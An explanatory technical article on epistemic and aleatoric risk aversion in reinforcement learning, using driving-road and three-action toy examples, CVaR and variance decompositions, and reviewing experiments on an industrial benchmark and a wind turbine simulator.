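# Epistemic and aleatoric risk aversion: experiments in which they lead to different policies

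## The two kinds of uncertainty and the two kinds of caution

A driver can take either of two roads to the same town. Years of records show that the valley road is icy one day in ten. Nobody has driven the bridge road, and the driver does not know whether its bridge will hold a car. A cautious driver has reason to avoid either road. Uncertainty from chance, like that about the ice, is called aleatoric (*alea* is Latin for a die), and uncertainty from missing knowledge, like that about the bridge, is called epistemic (*episteme* is Greek for knowledge). Software agents that choose actions face both. Their designers can make them averse to either kind or to the total, and several experiments offer evidence on whether that choice changes what an agent does.

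### The setting

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes as the standard framework for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a car's position, and picks an action, such as a turn. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives a number for what just happened. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. The return is the total reward from one run. A conventional agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy could produce.

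Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains even for an agent that fully knows the environment and the reward. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model of the environment or which reward function is true. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing whether a coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put even odds on both, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

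More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, as the usual description says, but only if the data comes from the right place. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region and carries no information about another. The uncertainty about the other region stays at one bit however many of these examples are added, but a single observation from that region removes it. Similarly, the driver learns nothing about the bridge from a thousand more trips on the valley road.

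The line between chance and ignorance also depends on what the agent can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can separate two classes of data that looked randomly mixed without it. A thermometer reading might do this for the ice. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that even a die roll, the usual example of pure chance, is a physical process. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the distinction as commonly drawn contains contradictions. The line is easier to draw in an experiment, because the experimenter decides what the agent can observe and which models it considers.

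### Splitting the variance

Write *m* for a candidate model of the world and *R* for the return. The law of total variance is:

Var(*R*) = Var over *m* of E[*R* | *m*] + average over *m* of Var(*R* | *m*)

The left side is the total variance of the return for someone who knows neither the true model nor the random outcomes. The first term on the right is the epistemic part, the variance of the expected return across models. The second term is the aleatoric part, the variance of the return within each model, averaged across models.

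Suppose a trip pays 10 if the car arrives and 0 if it does not. The driver has one model of the valley road, in which ice stops the car with probability 0.1, so the expected return is 9. The variance within that model is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9, and the variance across models is zero. Suppose also that nine in ten bridges of the bridge road's type in the district carry cars. The driver then puts probability 0.9 on a model in which the bridge trip always pays 10 and 0.1 on one in which it always pays 0. The return does not vary within either model, but the expected returns of 10 and 0 have a variance of 9 across the models. The total variance is again 9, all of it epistemic.

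On a single trip, the two roads offer the same odds of the same returns. An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often use this argument against separating the two uncertainties when an agent has to decide. The roads differ over repeated trips. If the driver must commit to one road for a hundred days, and ice on one day does not affect the next, the average daily return on the valley road has a variance of only 0.09. On the bridge road the variance is still 9, because the bridge either holds every day or fails every day. Rigter gives this as a reason to guard against a wrong model, but not against bad luck, when an agent will run the same policy many times.

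Real problems mix the two parts. The driver has two equally probable theories about a third road, the hill road: it is icy one day in ten, or one day in two. The expected returns are 9 and 5, with a mean of 7, so the variance across models is 4. The variances within the models are 9 and 25, which average 17. The total variance is therefore 21, which matches a direct calculation from the overall 0.3 chance of ice, 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 21.

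The split is exact, but *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that it summarises uncertainty using only second moments. Suppose a road yields 5 every day under one theory, and 10 or 0 with equal probability under another. Both expected returns are 5, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the theories disagree.

Aleatoric aversion penalizes the spread or the bad tail of outcomes within each candidate model. Epistemic aversion penalizes the spread or the bad tail of expected returns across candidate models or rewards. Pooled aversion penalizes the total spread from both sources. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, express all three with one formula. At each time step they multiply the epistemic variance of the cost by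 β² and the aleatoric variance by γ², add the two and take the square root. Setting γ to zero leaves epistemic aversion, setting β to zero leaves aleatoric aversion, and equal weights give pooled aversion.

### Conditional value at risk

Variance has a drawback as a measure of risk because it counts good luck as well as bad. An agent that scores the valley road by its mean return minus half its variance gives it 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If the payment for arriving rises from 10 to 14 and nothing else changes, the mean rises to 12.6 and the variance to 17.64, so the score falls to 3.78 even though no outcome has become worse.

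Many researchers therefore use conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For example, the ten equally likely returns −2, 2, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 have a mean of 8. At α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst two, −2 and 2, which is 0. At α = 0.5 it is the average of the worst five, which is 5.2, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. If the worst return were −200, CVaR at α = 0.2 would drop to −99, while the cut-off between the worst fifth and the rest would not change. Papers that work with losses average the highest values instead, which gives the same measure with the sign reversed.

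There is an equivalent form that algorithms can optimise. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use it for losses, and for returns it reads:

CVaR(*R*) = maximum over *v* of { *v* − (1/α) × E[max(*v* − *R*, 0)] }

In the ten-outcome example, the best *v* is 2, the edge of the tail. The average shortfall below 2 is 0.4. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 2, and subtracting the result from *v* gives 0 again.

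Applying CVaR once to the whole return can give a different result from applying it separately at each step. Rigter's example has two successive 50/50 events, which give four equally likely outcomes, and the worst two cost 4 and 2. With α = 0.5, applying CVaR to the whole return gives a cost of 3, the average of those two. Applying it at each step assumes the worse result of both events and gives 4.

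The two kinds of risk aversion differ in whether they average across models or within them. Aleatoric CVaR takes the lower tail of returns within each model, then averages over models. Epistemic CVaR takes the expected return within each model, then the lower tail of those expectations across models. Pooled CVaR combines the returns from every model into one distribution and takes its lower tail. At α = 0.2, the three measures give the following results.

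| Road | Expected return | Aleatoric CVaR | Epistemic CVaR | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley: ice one day in ten | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Bridge: sound (0.9) or not (0.1) | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Hill: ice one day in ten or one in two | 7 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

A driver with aleatoric aversion picks the bridge road over the valley road, a driver with epistemic aversion picks the valley road, and a driver with pooled aversion has no preference. These roads were chosen to meet the particular conditions that such a clean reversal needs.

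Löhr and colleagues distinguish similar orders of averaging, but over patients instead of candidate models. They object to calculating the tail risk for each patient and then averaging, because small risks for most patients can offset a large risk for a few. The same objection applies to models, since the bridge road scores 9 under aleatoric CVaR despite a one-in-ten chance that every trip fails.

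Published labels do not always match these definitions. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses a utility function *U* that curves downwards for a cautious agent. Its aleatoric objective averages E[*U*(*R*) | *m*] over the models, and its epistemic objective averages *U*(E[*R* | *m*]). The paper describes the aleatoric objective as sensitive only to randomness inside the models, but it is also sensitive to uncertainty about which model is correct. On the bridge road, for example, each model has one certain outcome, so the two objectives are identical. By the definitions above, the paper's aleatoric objective is a form of pooled aversion.

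### How an agent represents what it does not know

An agent needs some record of the possibilities it has not ruled out to be averse to missing knowledge. In Bayesian methods this is the posterior, the probabilities an agent gives to candidate models or rewards after seeing its data. The driver on the hill road starts with even odds on the two theories. Five clear days in a row have probability 0.59 under the theory of occasional ice and 0.03 under the theory of frequent ice, so the posterior on occasional ice rises to 0.95. The variance across models falls from 4 to about 0.8. The average variance within models also falls, from 17 to about 9.8, because the driver now gives little weight to the theory of frequent ice. If the theory of occasional ice is true, further data will take the epistemic part to zero and leave the aleatoric part at 9. Epistemic caution fades as the epistemic part shrinks.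 *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) shows that an agent averse to uncertainty about its model tends to undervalue its prospects, and that the error shrinks as data accumulate.

A set of models can represent epistemic uncertainty without assigning a probability to each model. Löhr and colleagues keep every crash probability under which the observed record is at least 0.15 times as likely as under the best-fitting one. After one safe crossing of a hazard, the set includes crash probabilities up to 0.85. The upper limit falls to 0.21 after eight safe crossings and 0.09 after twenty. A planner can then choose the policy whose worst expected return over the set is highest. This is an extreme form of epistemic risk aversion and, as Rigter observes, is neutral towards aleatoric risk.

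Computing an exact posterior is usually impractical for large neural networks, so many researchers instead train an ensemble of models on the same task and use their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (2024) explains that the members differ because training starts each one from different random weights. The law of total variance then applies with the members as the candidate models. Depeweg and colleagues do the equivalent with a posterior over network weights. They draw a number of models from it, simulate many runs in each, and calculate the average and variance of each model's results. The variance of those averages is the epistemic part, and the average of those variances is the aleatoric part. Disagreement among members is only a proxy for missing knowledge, and Young shows that it can reflect the training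 procedure instead.

An agent can be uncertain about the dynamics (the transition model) or about the reward. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis keep a posterior over both. Suppose the driver knows every road but not whether the passenger cares more about arriving early or about avoiding tolls. Each candidate reward function gives each route an expected return, and an agent with epistemic aversion penalises routes that do well under one candidate and badly under another. More driving would not resolve this uncertainty, but asking the passenger might.

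### What counts as evidence that the choice matters

The direct test is to give several agents the same task and data and vary only the kind of risk aversion. If the agents then visit different states or take different actions, the kind of aversion changed the policy. In the road example, we would give the same records and map to a driver with aleatoric aversion and a driver with epistemic aversion, then compare the routes they choose.

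A difference in score is weaker evidence. Two agents with the same policy can score differently because of luck in the test runs, and two separately trained agents can differ because one training run went better. Equal scores don't show that two policies are the same, since drivers who always took opposite roads would average the same 9 over many such maps. An agent with a heavy epistemic penalty and an agent with a light aleatoric one also differ in how cautious they are, as well as in what they are cautious about, so a good comparison tries several strengths of each penalty.

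A full comparison needs at least four agents: one with no aversion, one with only aleatoric aversion, one with only epistemic aversion, and one with both or with pooled aversion. Many papers instead report an ablation, which reruns a method without one component to see what that component contributed. Removing the epistemic penalty from an agent that has both shows what the penalty adds when aleatoric aversion is already present. It doesn't test an agent with only epistemic aversion, so that agent's behavior can only be inferred from the setup, however plausibly.

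Experimenters can also keep the agent the same and vary the world, for instance by changing how many days of records the agent receives while the odds of ice stay the same. If the agent's route changes, it is responding to how much it has learned. That alone does not establish that an agent with a different kind of aversion would have taken a different route.

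## When the two kinds of caution choose different actions

Whether aleatoric and epistemic aversion lead to different policies depends on the available actions and on how much the agent has learned. An experiment cannot reveal a difference if both kinds of caution favour the same action in its task. The conditions for a difference follow from the objectives the agents maximise, and an example with three actions shows most of these conditions.

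### The four objectives

Suppose four agents have simulated the same policy many times in each of several candidate models. They could score its returns in four ways:

Risk-neutral score = average over *m* of E[*R* | *m*]

Aleatoric-averse score = average over *m* of CVaR(*R* | *m*)

Epistemic-averse score = CVaR over *m* of E[*R* | *m*]

Pooled score = CVaR of *R*, with the model and the outcome both random

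Each agent then picks the policy with the highest score.

*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) attributes the epistemic-averse objective to earlier work on "soft-robust" planning, in which an agent applies a risk measure to its posterior over models. It criticises this objective for leaving the agent neutral towards aleatoric risk. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) generalises the objective by letting other risk measures replace CVaR. The agent plans for the worst model if the measure is the minimum, and is risk-neutral if it is the average.

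*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) proposed the pooled objective. Its motivating example is an automated taxi whose direct route through the city centre is fastest on average. Occasionally the trip is extremely slow because heavy traffic that the taxi could not know about at the start of the day combines with bad luck at the traffic lights.

The decision rule of Löhr and colleagues has a separate setting for each kind of caution. One controls how many models the agent treats as plausible, and the other how far into the tail of outcomes it looks. An agent that keeps only the best-fitting model is cautious only about chance, while one that keeps the whole set of plausible models but averages over all outcomes is cautious only about what it doesn't know.

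### A choice among three actions

Suppose an agent has two equally likely models of its environment and must choose one of three actions. Action N (noisy) pays 0 or 20, depending on the flip of a coin that the agent knows is fair. Action U (unknown) always pays 2 under one model and always pays 20 under the other. Action S (safe) always pays 8. With α = 0.5, CVaR is the average of the worst half of a distribution.

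| Agent | Score of N | Score of U | Score of S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 11 | 8 | U |
| Aleatoric-averse | 0 | 11 | 8 | U |
| Epistemic-averse | 10 | 2 | 8 | N |
| Pooled | 0 | 2 | 8 | S |

The aleatoric-averse agent scores N at 0 because the worst half of the coin's outcomes is 0 under both models. U involves no chance once the model is fixed, so the agent averages its returns of 2 and 20 to get 11, and chooses U. The epistemic-averse agent scores each action by its expected return under the worse model, which is 10 for N and 2 for U, so it chooses N. The pooled agent penalizes both N and U and takes the safe 8, which neither of the other cautious agents chooses.

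The risk-neutral and aleatoric-averse agents both choose U. An experiment that compared only those two would show no effect of caution, even though two other kinds of caution change the action.

The result also depends on how strong the caution is. As α rises from 0.5 towards 1, the tail widens and each cautious agent comes closer to risk neutrality. The pooled agent switches from S to U when α passes 0.75, and the epistemic-averse agent switches from N to U when α passes 0.9. Above 0.9 all four agents choose U.

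### Two ways to be averse to both

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes prove a result that helps explain the pooled agent's choice. Pooled CVaR equals the expected return against an imagined adversary that can multiply the probability of any combination of model and events by at most 1/α. The adversary can make bad models more likely, bad luck within a model more likely, or both, as long as the product of the two factors is at most 1/α. At α = 0.5, this limit is 2. Against U, the adversary doubles the probability of the model in which U's return is 2. Against N, it doubles the probability of losing the coin flip.

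An epistemic-averse agent faces an adversary who can change only the probabilities of models, and an aleatoric-averse agent faces one who can change only the luck. The pooled score of an action is therefore never higher than either of the other two cautious scores. So if an action with a guaranteed return, like S, is the first choice of either the aleatoric-averse or the epistemic-averse agent, it is also a first choice for the pooled agent. The table shows that the reverse does not hold.

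An agent can also combine the two aversions by nesting them, taking the CVaR of outcomes within each model and then the CVaR of those results across models. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) calls this composite risk. Nesting can be more cautious than pooling. Suppose an action yields 0 or 8 with equal probability under one model, and 4 or 12 with equal probability under the other. At α = 0.5, the pooled score is the average of the two lowest outcomes, 0 and 4, which is 2. Nesting takes 0 from the first model and 4 from the second, then keeps the lower value, 0. Nesting can also be less cautious. If an action yields 0 with probability 0.25 and 100 otherwise under one model, and always yields 60 under the other, the nested score is 50 and the pooled score is 45.

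Another measure, the entropic risk measure, scores a return *R* as −(1/β) × log E[exp(−β*R*)], where a higher β means more caution. Hau and colleagues show that nesting and pooling always give the same score under this measure when they use the same β.

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues tested how closely the combinations match when the risk measure is CVaR. They generated random mixtures of 100 normal distributions and calculated the pooled score, which is the CVaR of each mixture as a whole. The nested score was closer to the pooled score than the average of the separate distributions' CVaRs was. That average always understated the risk, most clearly when α was 0.5 or lower. The researchers call this average "additive", but by the definitions used here it is the aleatoric-averse score, so it leaves out the risk of having the wrong model. The test compared risk estimates and involved no choice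 of action.

### Choices over several steps

Dynamic programming, the standard method for planning many steps ahead, computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Benyamine and colleagues prove that this method rarely works for epistemic aversion. Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and meet a monotonicity condition, it works only if the agent plans for the worst model, the best model or the average. An agent that uses CVaR must either use a different algorithm or apply CVaR separately at each step, which changes the objective.

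The change can alter the agent's choices. Suppose there is a fourth action, W, which pays 20 under the model in which U pays 2, and 2 under the model in which U pays 20. The agent must commit in advance to two actions. Taking U and then W pays 22 whichever model is true, while taking N twice has an expected return of 20 under both models. An agent averse only to epistemic risk therefore prefers U and then W if it scores the whole run. If it instead applies CVaR at each step, it gives U and W a score of 2 each, for a total of 4, and takes N twice.

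### How the choices change with data

If data reveal the true model, no agent has any epistemic uncertainty left about the three actions. If U returns 20, every agent chooses U. If U returns 2, the epistemic-averse agent scores each action by its expected return and chooses N, like the risk-neutral agent. The pooled agent chooses S, like the aleatoric-averse agent, because only aleatoric risk remains. The epistemic-averse and aleatoric-averse agents therefore still disagree when U returns 2.

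Partial evidence, such as a report from a witness who is sometimes wrong, would change the probability that U pays only 2 without making it 0 or 1. The table shows each agent's choice at α = 0.5 for every value of that probability.

| Probability that U pays 2 | Risk-neutral | Aleatoric-averse | Epistemic-averse | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | U | U | U | U |
| 0.28 to 0.33 | U | U | N | U |
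| 0.33 to 0.56 | U | U | N | S |
| 0.56 to 0.67 | N | U | N | S |
| Above 0.67 | N | S | N | S |

Two agents can agree at one stage of learning and disagree at another. The risk-neutral and aleatoric-averse agents make the same choice until the probability reaches 0.56, while the risk-neutral and epistemic-averse agents differ only between 0.28 and 0.56. An experiment that tests only one dataset size could therefore miss a difference between two agents.

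If the agents must gather their own data, the kind of caution also affects what they learn. Trying U once reveals the true model, and both the risk-neutral and the aleatoric-averse agents try it immediately. The epistemic-averse agent takes N and the pooled agent takes S, neither of which gives any information about U. Unless these two agents value information, each will keep repeating its first choice, even if U yields 20 every time.

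### When the agents agree

If outcomes are deterministic, each model predicts a single return for each policy. The CVaR of a single return is that return, so the aleatoric-averse agent behaves like the risk-neutral one. With only one return per model, the pooled agent also behaves like the epistemic-averse one. An experiment in a deterministic world, such as the Lavaland grid used to study uncertain rewards, can therefore test epistemic aversion but cannot compare it with aleatoric aversion, which has no effect there.

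With ample data, by contrast, the posterior settles on one model, so the epistemic-averse agent becomes risk-neutral and the pooled agent becomes aleatoric-averse. This may explain why an epistemic-averse agent and a risk-neutral agent behaved almost identically in a grid world experiment that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis reported in 2019. Averaged over about 100 runs, the agents differed only slightly in how often they fell. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis note that uncertainty about the model shrinks as the agent observes more transitions. They did not repeat the comparison with little data, so it is an inference that shrinking uncertainty made the two agents alike. The experiment also had no aleatoric-averse agent.

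The cautious agents also agree when noise and missing knowledge occur in the same place. For example, a single action in place of N and U could pay 0 or 4 on a fair coin flip under one model, and 0 or 40 under the other. Its expected return is 11, so the risk-neutral agent takes it. Its aleatoric-averse score is 0, its epistemic-averse score is 2 and its pooled score is 0, so all three cautious agents choose the safe 8. An experimenter could see from this choice that caution changed the policy, but not which kind of caution the agent had.

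This agreement depends on the aleatoric-averse agent's estimates including the noise. In a simulated driving task with hazards that were both noisy and unfamiliar, Löhr and colleagues tested an agent that minimised CVaR using its best estimate of the crash probability in each hazardous cell. While the data contained no crashes, that estimate was zero, so the agent's predicted outcomes had no bad tail and it drove into the hazard. A second agent used the same CVaR objective but kept a set of plausible crash probabilities, and it avoided the hazard.

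Finally, one action may be best by every measure. If U pays 12 under the worse model instead of 2, its score is 16 for the risk-neutral and aleatoric-averse agents and 12 for the other two. Both scores are higher than any score for N or S, so all four agents choose U even though they value it differently.

### When both uncertainties follow a normal distribution

Normal distributions give an exact version of these conditions. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, consider an ensemble in which each model predicts a normally distributed next state. The standard deviation within each model is σ_A, and the models' means are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E. They also assume that value rises or falls in a straight line with the state, with slope *K*. The pooled CVaR is then:

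pooled CVaR = average value − |*K*| × c(α) × √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

The multiplier c(α) is exp(−*z*²/2) / (α√(2π)), where *z* is the point below which a fraction α of a standard normal distribution lies. It is about 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1, so a smaller α gives a larger penalty.

The pooled agent's penalty depends only on the sum of the two variances. An action with σ_E = 3 and σ_A = 4 has the same total standard deviation, 5, as one with σ_E = 4 and σ_A = 3. With *K* = 1 and α = 0.1, the agent subtracts about 8.8 from the value of each.

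Under the same assumptions, an epistemic-averse agent subtracts c(α) × σ_E, which is about 5.3 for the first action and 7.0 for the second. An aleatoric-averse agent subtracts c(α) × σ_A, which is about 7.0 for the first action and 5.3 for the second. These two agents therefore choose different actions when the actions' average values differ by less than c(α), which is 1.75 here. If the averages differ by more, both agents choose the action with the higher average, as the pooled agent always does.

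More generally, an aleatoric-averse agent prefers the first of two actions if its advantage in average value exceeds c(α) times its extra σ_A. An epistemic-averse agent makes the same comparison using the extra σ_E. The agents disagree only if the advantage lies between these two thresholds. In a task where noisier actions are also less familiar to the same degree, the thresholds are equal and the agents cannot disagree.

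The paper uses this result to justify 1R2R, an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset with a pooled penalty, and describes the approach as "agnostic to the source of uncertainty". It illustrates the approach with a one-step task and an ensemble of neural networks. An agent that maximised expected value chose the action 1, outside the range of the data. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 had the highest expected value, but CVaR at α = 0.1 ranked −0.35 above it because the outcomes of 0.4 varied more. The pattern resembles the choice among U, N and S. An epistemic-averse agent might well have chosen 0.4, but this is an inference from the setup, because the example compares only a risk-neutral score with a pooled one.

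### How quickly epistemic pessimism fades

The examples so far treat knowledge as either complete or missing, but learning is usually gradual. Wang and Zhou prove how an epistemic-averse agent's pessimism changes along the way. Their agent applies CVaR at each step to its posterior over transition models. The theorem compares the value that this agent gives to a fixed policy with the policy's true expected return. In the notation used here, where a smaller α means more caution, the average shortfall added at each step for large datasets is about:

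γ × c(α) × (standard deviation of the next state's value) / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of times the policy's action appears in the data for that state. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives to value one step later. The multiplier c(α) is the same as in the normal case, because the agent's uncertainty about an expected value becomes approximately normal as data accumulate.

Suppose the next state's value has a standard deviation of 10 and γ is 0.9. At α = 0.5, the average shortfall is about 0.72 after 100 observations and 0.36 after 400, so halving it takes four times the data. Stronger caution raises the shortfall after 100 observations to about 1.6 at α = 0.1 and 2.4 at α = 0.01. Shortfalls also add up over the run. If every state has the same shortfall, the total is ten times that amount when γ is 0.9.

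These figures are averages over possible datasets. The theorem also gives the spread around them, which implies that for some datasets the one-step error is positive and the agent overvalues the policy despite its caution. This would happen for about one dataset in five at α = 0.5 and about one in 25 at α = 0.1.

Wang and Zhou checked the theorem on Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes. They fixed the policy to the one that is best in the true environment and calculated the agent's valuation of it from datasets of 10,000 to a million transitions, with 500 repetitions. As the datasets grew, the errors approached the predicted distribution. Because the policy was fixed, neither the theorem nor this check shows that an epistemic-averse agent would act differently from any other agent. The theorem also assumes that the data on the policy's action in every state grow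 in proportion to the whole dataset. If the agent never visits a state, more data from elsewhere would not reduce the shortfall there.

The formula also connects the two uncertainties, since the shortfall is larger when the next state's value is noisier. This is because the average of a noisy quantity takes more observations to learn. In the three-action example, the agent knew that N's coin was fair. If it instead has to learn the odds, and half of *n* flips have come up heads, the epistemic-averse score of N is about 10 − 8/√*n* when α = 0.5, by the same approximation. After four flips the score is 6, so the agent prefers the safe 8, as an aleatoric-averse agent would if U were not on offer. After about 16 flips the two options score the same, and after 100 flips N scores 9.2 and the epistemic-averse agent chooses it. An aleatoric-averse agent would still refuse N, however many flips it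 had seen.

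## Experiments that set the two penalties separately

In a 2018 conference paper, Depeweg and colleagues tested a learner with separate weights for epistemic and aleatoric risk aversion on two simulated machines. The best policies came from epistemic aversion alone on one machine and from strong aleatoric aversion on the other. Several later studies also weighted the two uncertainties separately, but most of them either encouraged the agent to explore what it did not know or left out one of the agents needed for a full comparison.

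### A learner with two weights

Depeweg and colleagues work on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset without interacting further with the environment. The data are records from a machine that is already running, and each record lists a state, an action and the state that followed. The designer also assigns each state a score, with lower totals being better.

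The learner first fits a model of the machine, a Bayesian neural network with latent variables. A Bayesian network has a posterior over many possible sets of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than a single set. The latent variable is an extra input that takes a new random value at every prediction. It represents influences missing from the records, such as a gust of wind, and allows for noise of irregular shape, such as a next state that is either high or low but rarely in between. The network also adds normally distributed noise to its output. Variation from the weights is epistemic, and variation from the latent variable and the output noise is aleatoric, although how well the model separates the two depends on how training approximates the posterior.

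To test a policy, the learner draws *M* sets of network weights from the posterior and simulates *N* runs with each set, changing only the noise between runs that share the same weights. The industrial experiment used *M* = 50, *N* = 25 and runs of 100 steps, for a total of 1,250 simulated runs from one starting state.

Suppose instead that *M* is 2 and *N* is 3, and that the costs at some step are 2, 4 and 6 under the first set of network weights and 9, 10 and 11 under the second. The two sets of costs average 4 and 10, and the variance of these averages, 9, is the epistemic part. The variances within the two sets are 2.67 and 0.67, and their average, 1.67, is the aleatoric part. With β = 4 and γ = 0, the learner adds 4 × √9 = 12 to the expected cost of 7. With β = 0 and γ = 4, it adds 4 × √1.67, or about 5.2. With both at 4, it adds about 13.1. The learner sums these penalised costs over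 all the steps and adjusts the policy, another neural network, to lower the sum.

The penalty applies to the cost at each step, not to the total. Depeweg and colleagues chose this because low risk at every step implies low risk overall, but not the reverse. If a fair coin decides whether a cost of 10 falls on the first step or the second, the total is always 10, but the standard deviation at each step is 5 and the learner penalises both. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis objected in 2019 that the risk in the total return matters more for long-term planning.

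The two weights also interact, because both parts are under one square root. If the epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations are both 1, setting β to 1 raises the penalty from 0 to 1 when γ is 0, but only from 7.5 to about 7.57 when γ is 7.5. An agent with a large noise penalty therefore responds weakly to a small epistemic one.

The estimator also doesn't separate the two parts perfectly. Because it averages over only 25 runs, its estimate of the epistemic part includes about 4% of the aleatoric variance. This would matter only where noise is much larger than model uncertainty.

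### Why the epistemic penalty targets model bias

A policy that looks good inside a model can do badly on the real machine. Depeweg and colleagues measure this gap, which they call model bias, by comparing the average cost at each step in the two settings:

model bias = sum over *t* of (E_true[*c*_t] − E[*c*_t])²

Here *c*_t is the cost at step *t*, E_true is the average on the real machine and E is the model's predicted average. The learner cannot calculate E_true because it does not know the real dynamics, so the derivation assumes that the true network weights are one more draw from the posterior. The expected squared gap between the two averages at each step is then the variance of the average cost across draws, which is the epistemic part.

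In the example above, the model predicts a cost of 7. The real average is 4 if the first set of network weights is correct and 10 if the second is. The prediction differs from the real average by 3 in both cases, and the square of that difference is the epistemic variance, 9. The spread of costs within each set doesn't affect this variance, because the difference is between averages, where the noise cancels out.

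*Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the same team, uses the absolute gap instead of its square. The epistemic standard deviation, summed over the steps, is then an upper bound on the expected bias. For example, if the first set had probability 0.9 and the second 0.1, the expected absolute gap would be 1.08 and the standard deviation 1.8.

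The derivation depends on its assumption about the posterior. If every draw has the same error, perhaps because the records contain no example of some failure, the draws differ little and the epistemic penalty is small even though the model bias is large.

Depeweg and colleagues judged each policy by its average cost and model bias on the true simulator. The epistemic penalty estimates model bias, so it has an advantage in this test. A noise penalty has no such advantage, because steadier costs do not improve a policy's score on either measure.

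### Two machines with opposite results

The first machine was the industrial benchmark, a public simulator with properties taken from real industrial systems. A policy adjusts three settings: velocity, gain and shift. The policy that produced the 30,000 records mostly kept velocity and gain between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The learner therefore had no evidence about large parts of the state space.

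Depeweg and colleagues varied β at each of several fixed values of γ. They tested a risk-neutral agent, agents with only one kind of aversion, and agents with both, including pooled agents with β equal to γ. The risk-neutral policy had high model bias and a high real cost, and they took this as a sign that it had overfitted the model. Raising β reduced the bias but increased the average cost. The trade-off between bias and average cost was best with no aversion to noise (γ = 0).

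They also tried a cruder measure of ignorance, the distance from each simulated state to the nearest recorded one. It produced a similar pattern with a worse trade-off. In an earlier paper, they had found that the epistemic penalty gave better trade-offs than a pooled penalty on this simulator, for values of β up to 5. That comparison did not include an agent averse only to noise.

Depeweg and colleagues ran three policies 100 times each on the true simulator, always from the same starting state. For the risk-neutral policy, the real cost diverged from the predicted cost after about step 20. With only the epistemic penalty (β = 4, γ = 0), the average predicted and real costs stayed close, and the real cost was lower than for the risk-neutral policy. With only the aleatoric penalty (β = 0, γ = 4), the model bias was slightly higher than with the epistemic penalty, but the costs varied less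 from run to run.

This is better evidence of different policies than a gap in final scores, because each penalty changed a different feature of the runs, the one it was meant to change. However, the runs cover only one starting state and one trained policy for each setting. The equal values of 4 also do not make the two agents equally cautious, since the size of each penalty depends on how much of that uncertainty the task contains.

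The second machine was a wind turbine, simulated in a modified version of HAWC2, which engineers use to study turbine dynamics. The policy had to maximise energy output. The learner had only about 5,000 records, from a policy that barely moved away from a neutral action. The best trade-offs came from policies with γ = 7.5, which were strongly averse to noise. However, β varied along each curve, so this result does not establish that an agent averse only to noise was the best.

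Depeweg and colleagues attribute the result to turbulence. In a turbine, the noisy states are also those where turbulence strongly affects the average cost, so a policy that avoids noise also avoids high-cost states. Noise aversion could therefore do well on two measures that do not include steadiness. On the industrial benchmark, avoiding noise brought no such benefit, and the noise penalty conflicted with the penalty that kept the policy close to familiar states.

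Both sets of records covered only a small part of what the machine could do, so narrow data alone cannot explain the reversal. The limited size of the turbine data may have contributed. Depeweg and colleagues expected that learning how actions affect the reward from so few records would be very hard, and the estimated noise may have indicated low rewards that the model had not learned to predict. This is an inference, because they did not vary the noise or the number of records on either machine. The simulators differed in both respects and many others, so the experiments establish that the better penalty depends on the task, but not which feature of the task determines it.

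### When separating the uncertainties changes nothing

The same network can also be used to choose which data to collect. The learner then seeks epistemic uncertainty instead of avoiding it, because a new observation is most useful where knowledge is poorest. Depeweg and colleagues compared a learner that ranked possible observations by epistemic uncertainty with one that ranked them by total uncertainty. In each of 150 rounds, each learner picked five inputs from 50 candidates and retrained. The table gives the average test log-likelihood over five repeats; higher values mean better predictions.

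| Task | Ranked by epistemic uncertainty | Ranked by total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that varies with the input | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 |
| Noise with two branches | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 |
| Canoe on a turbulent river | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 |

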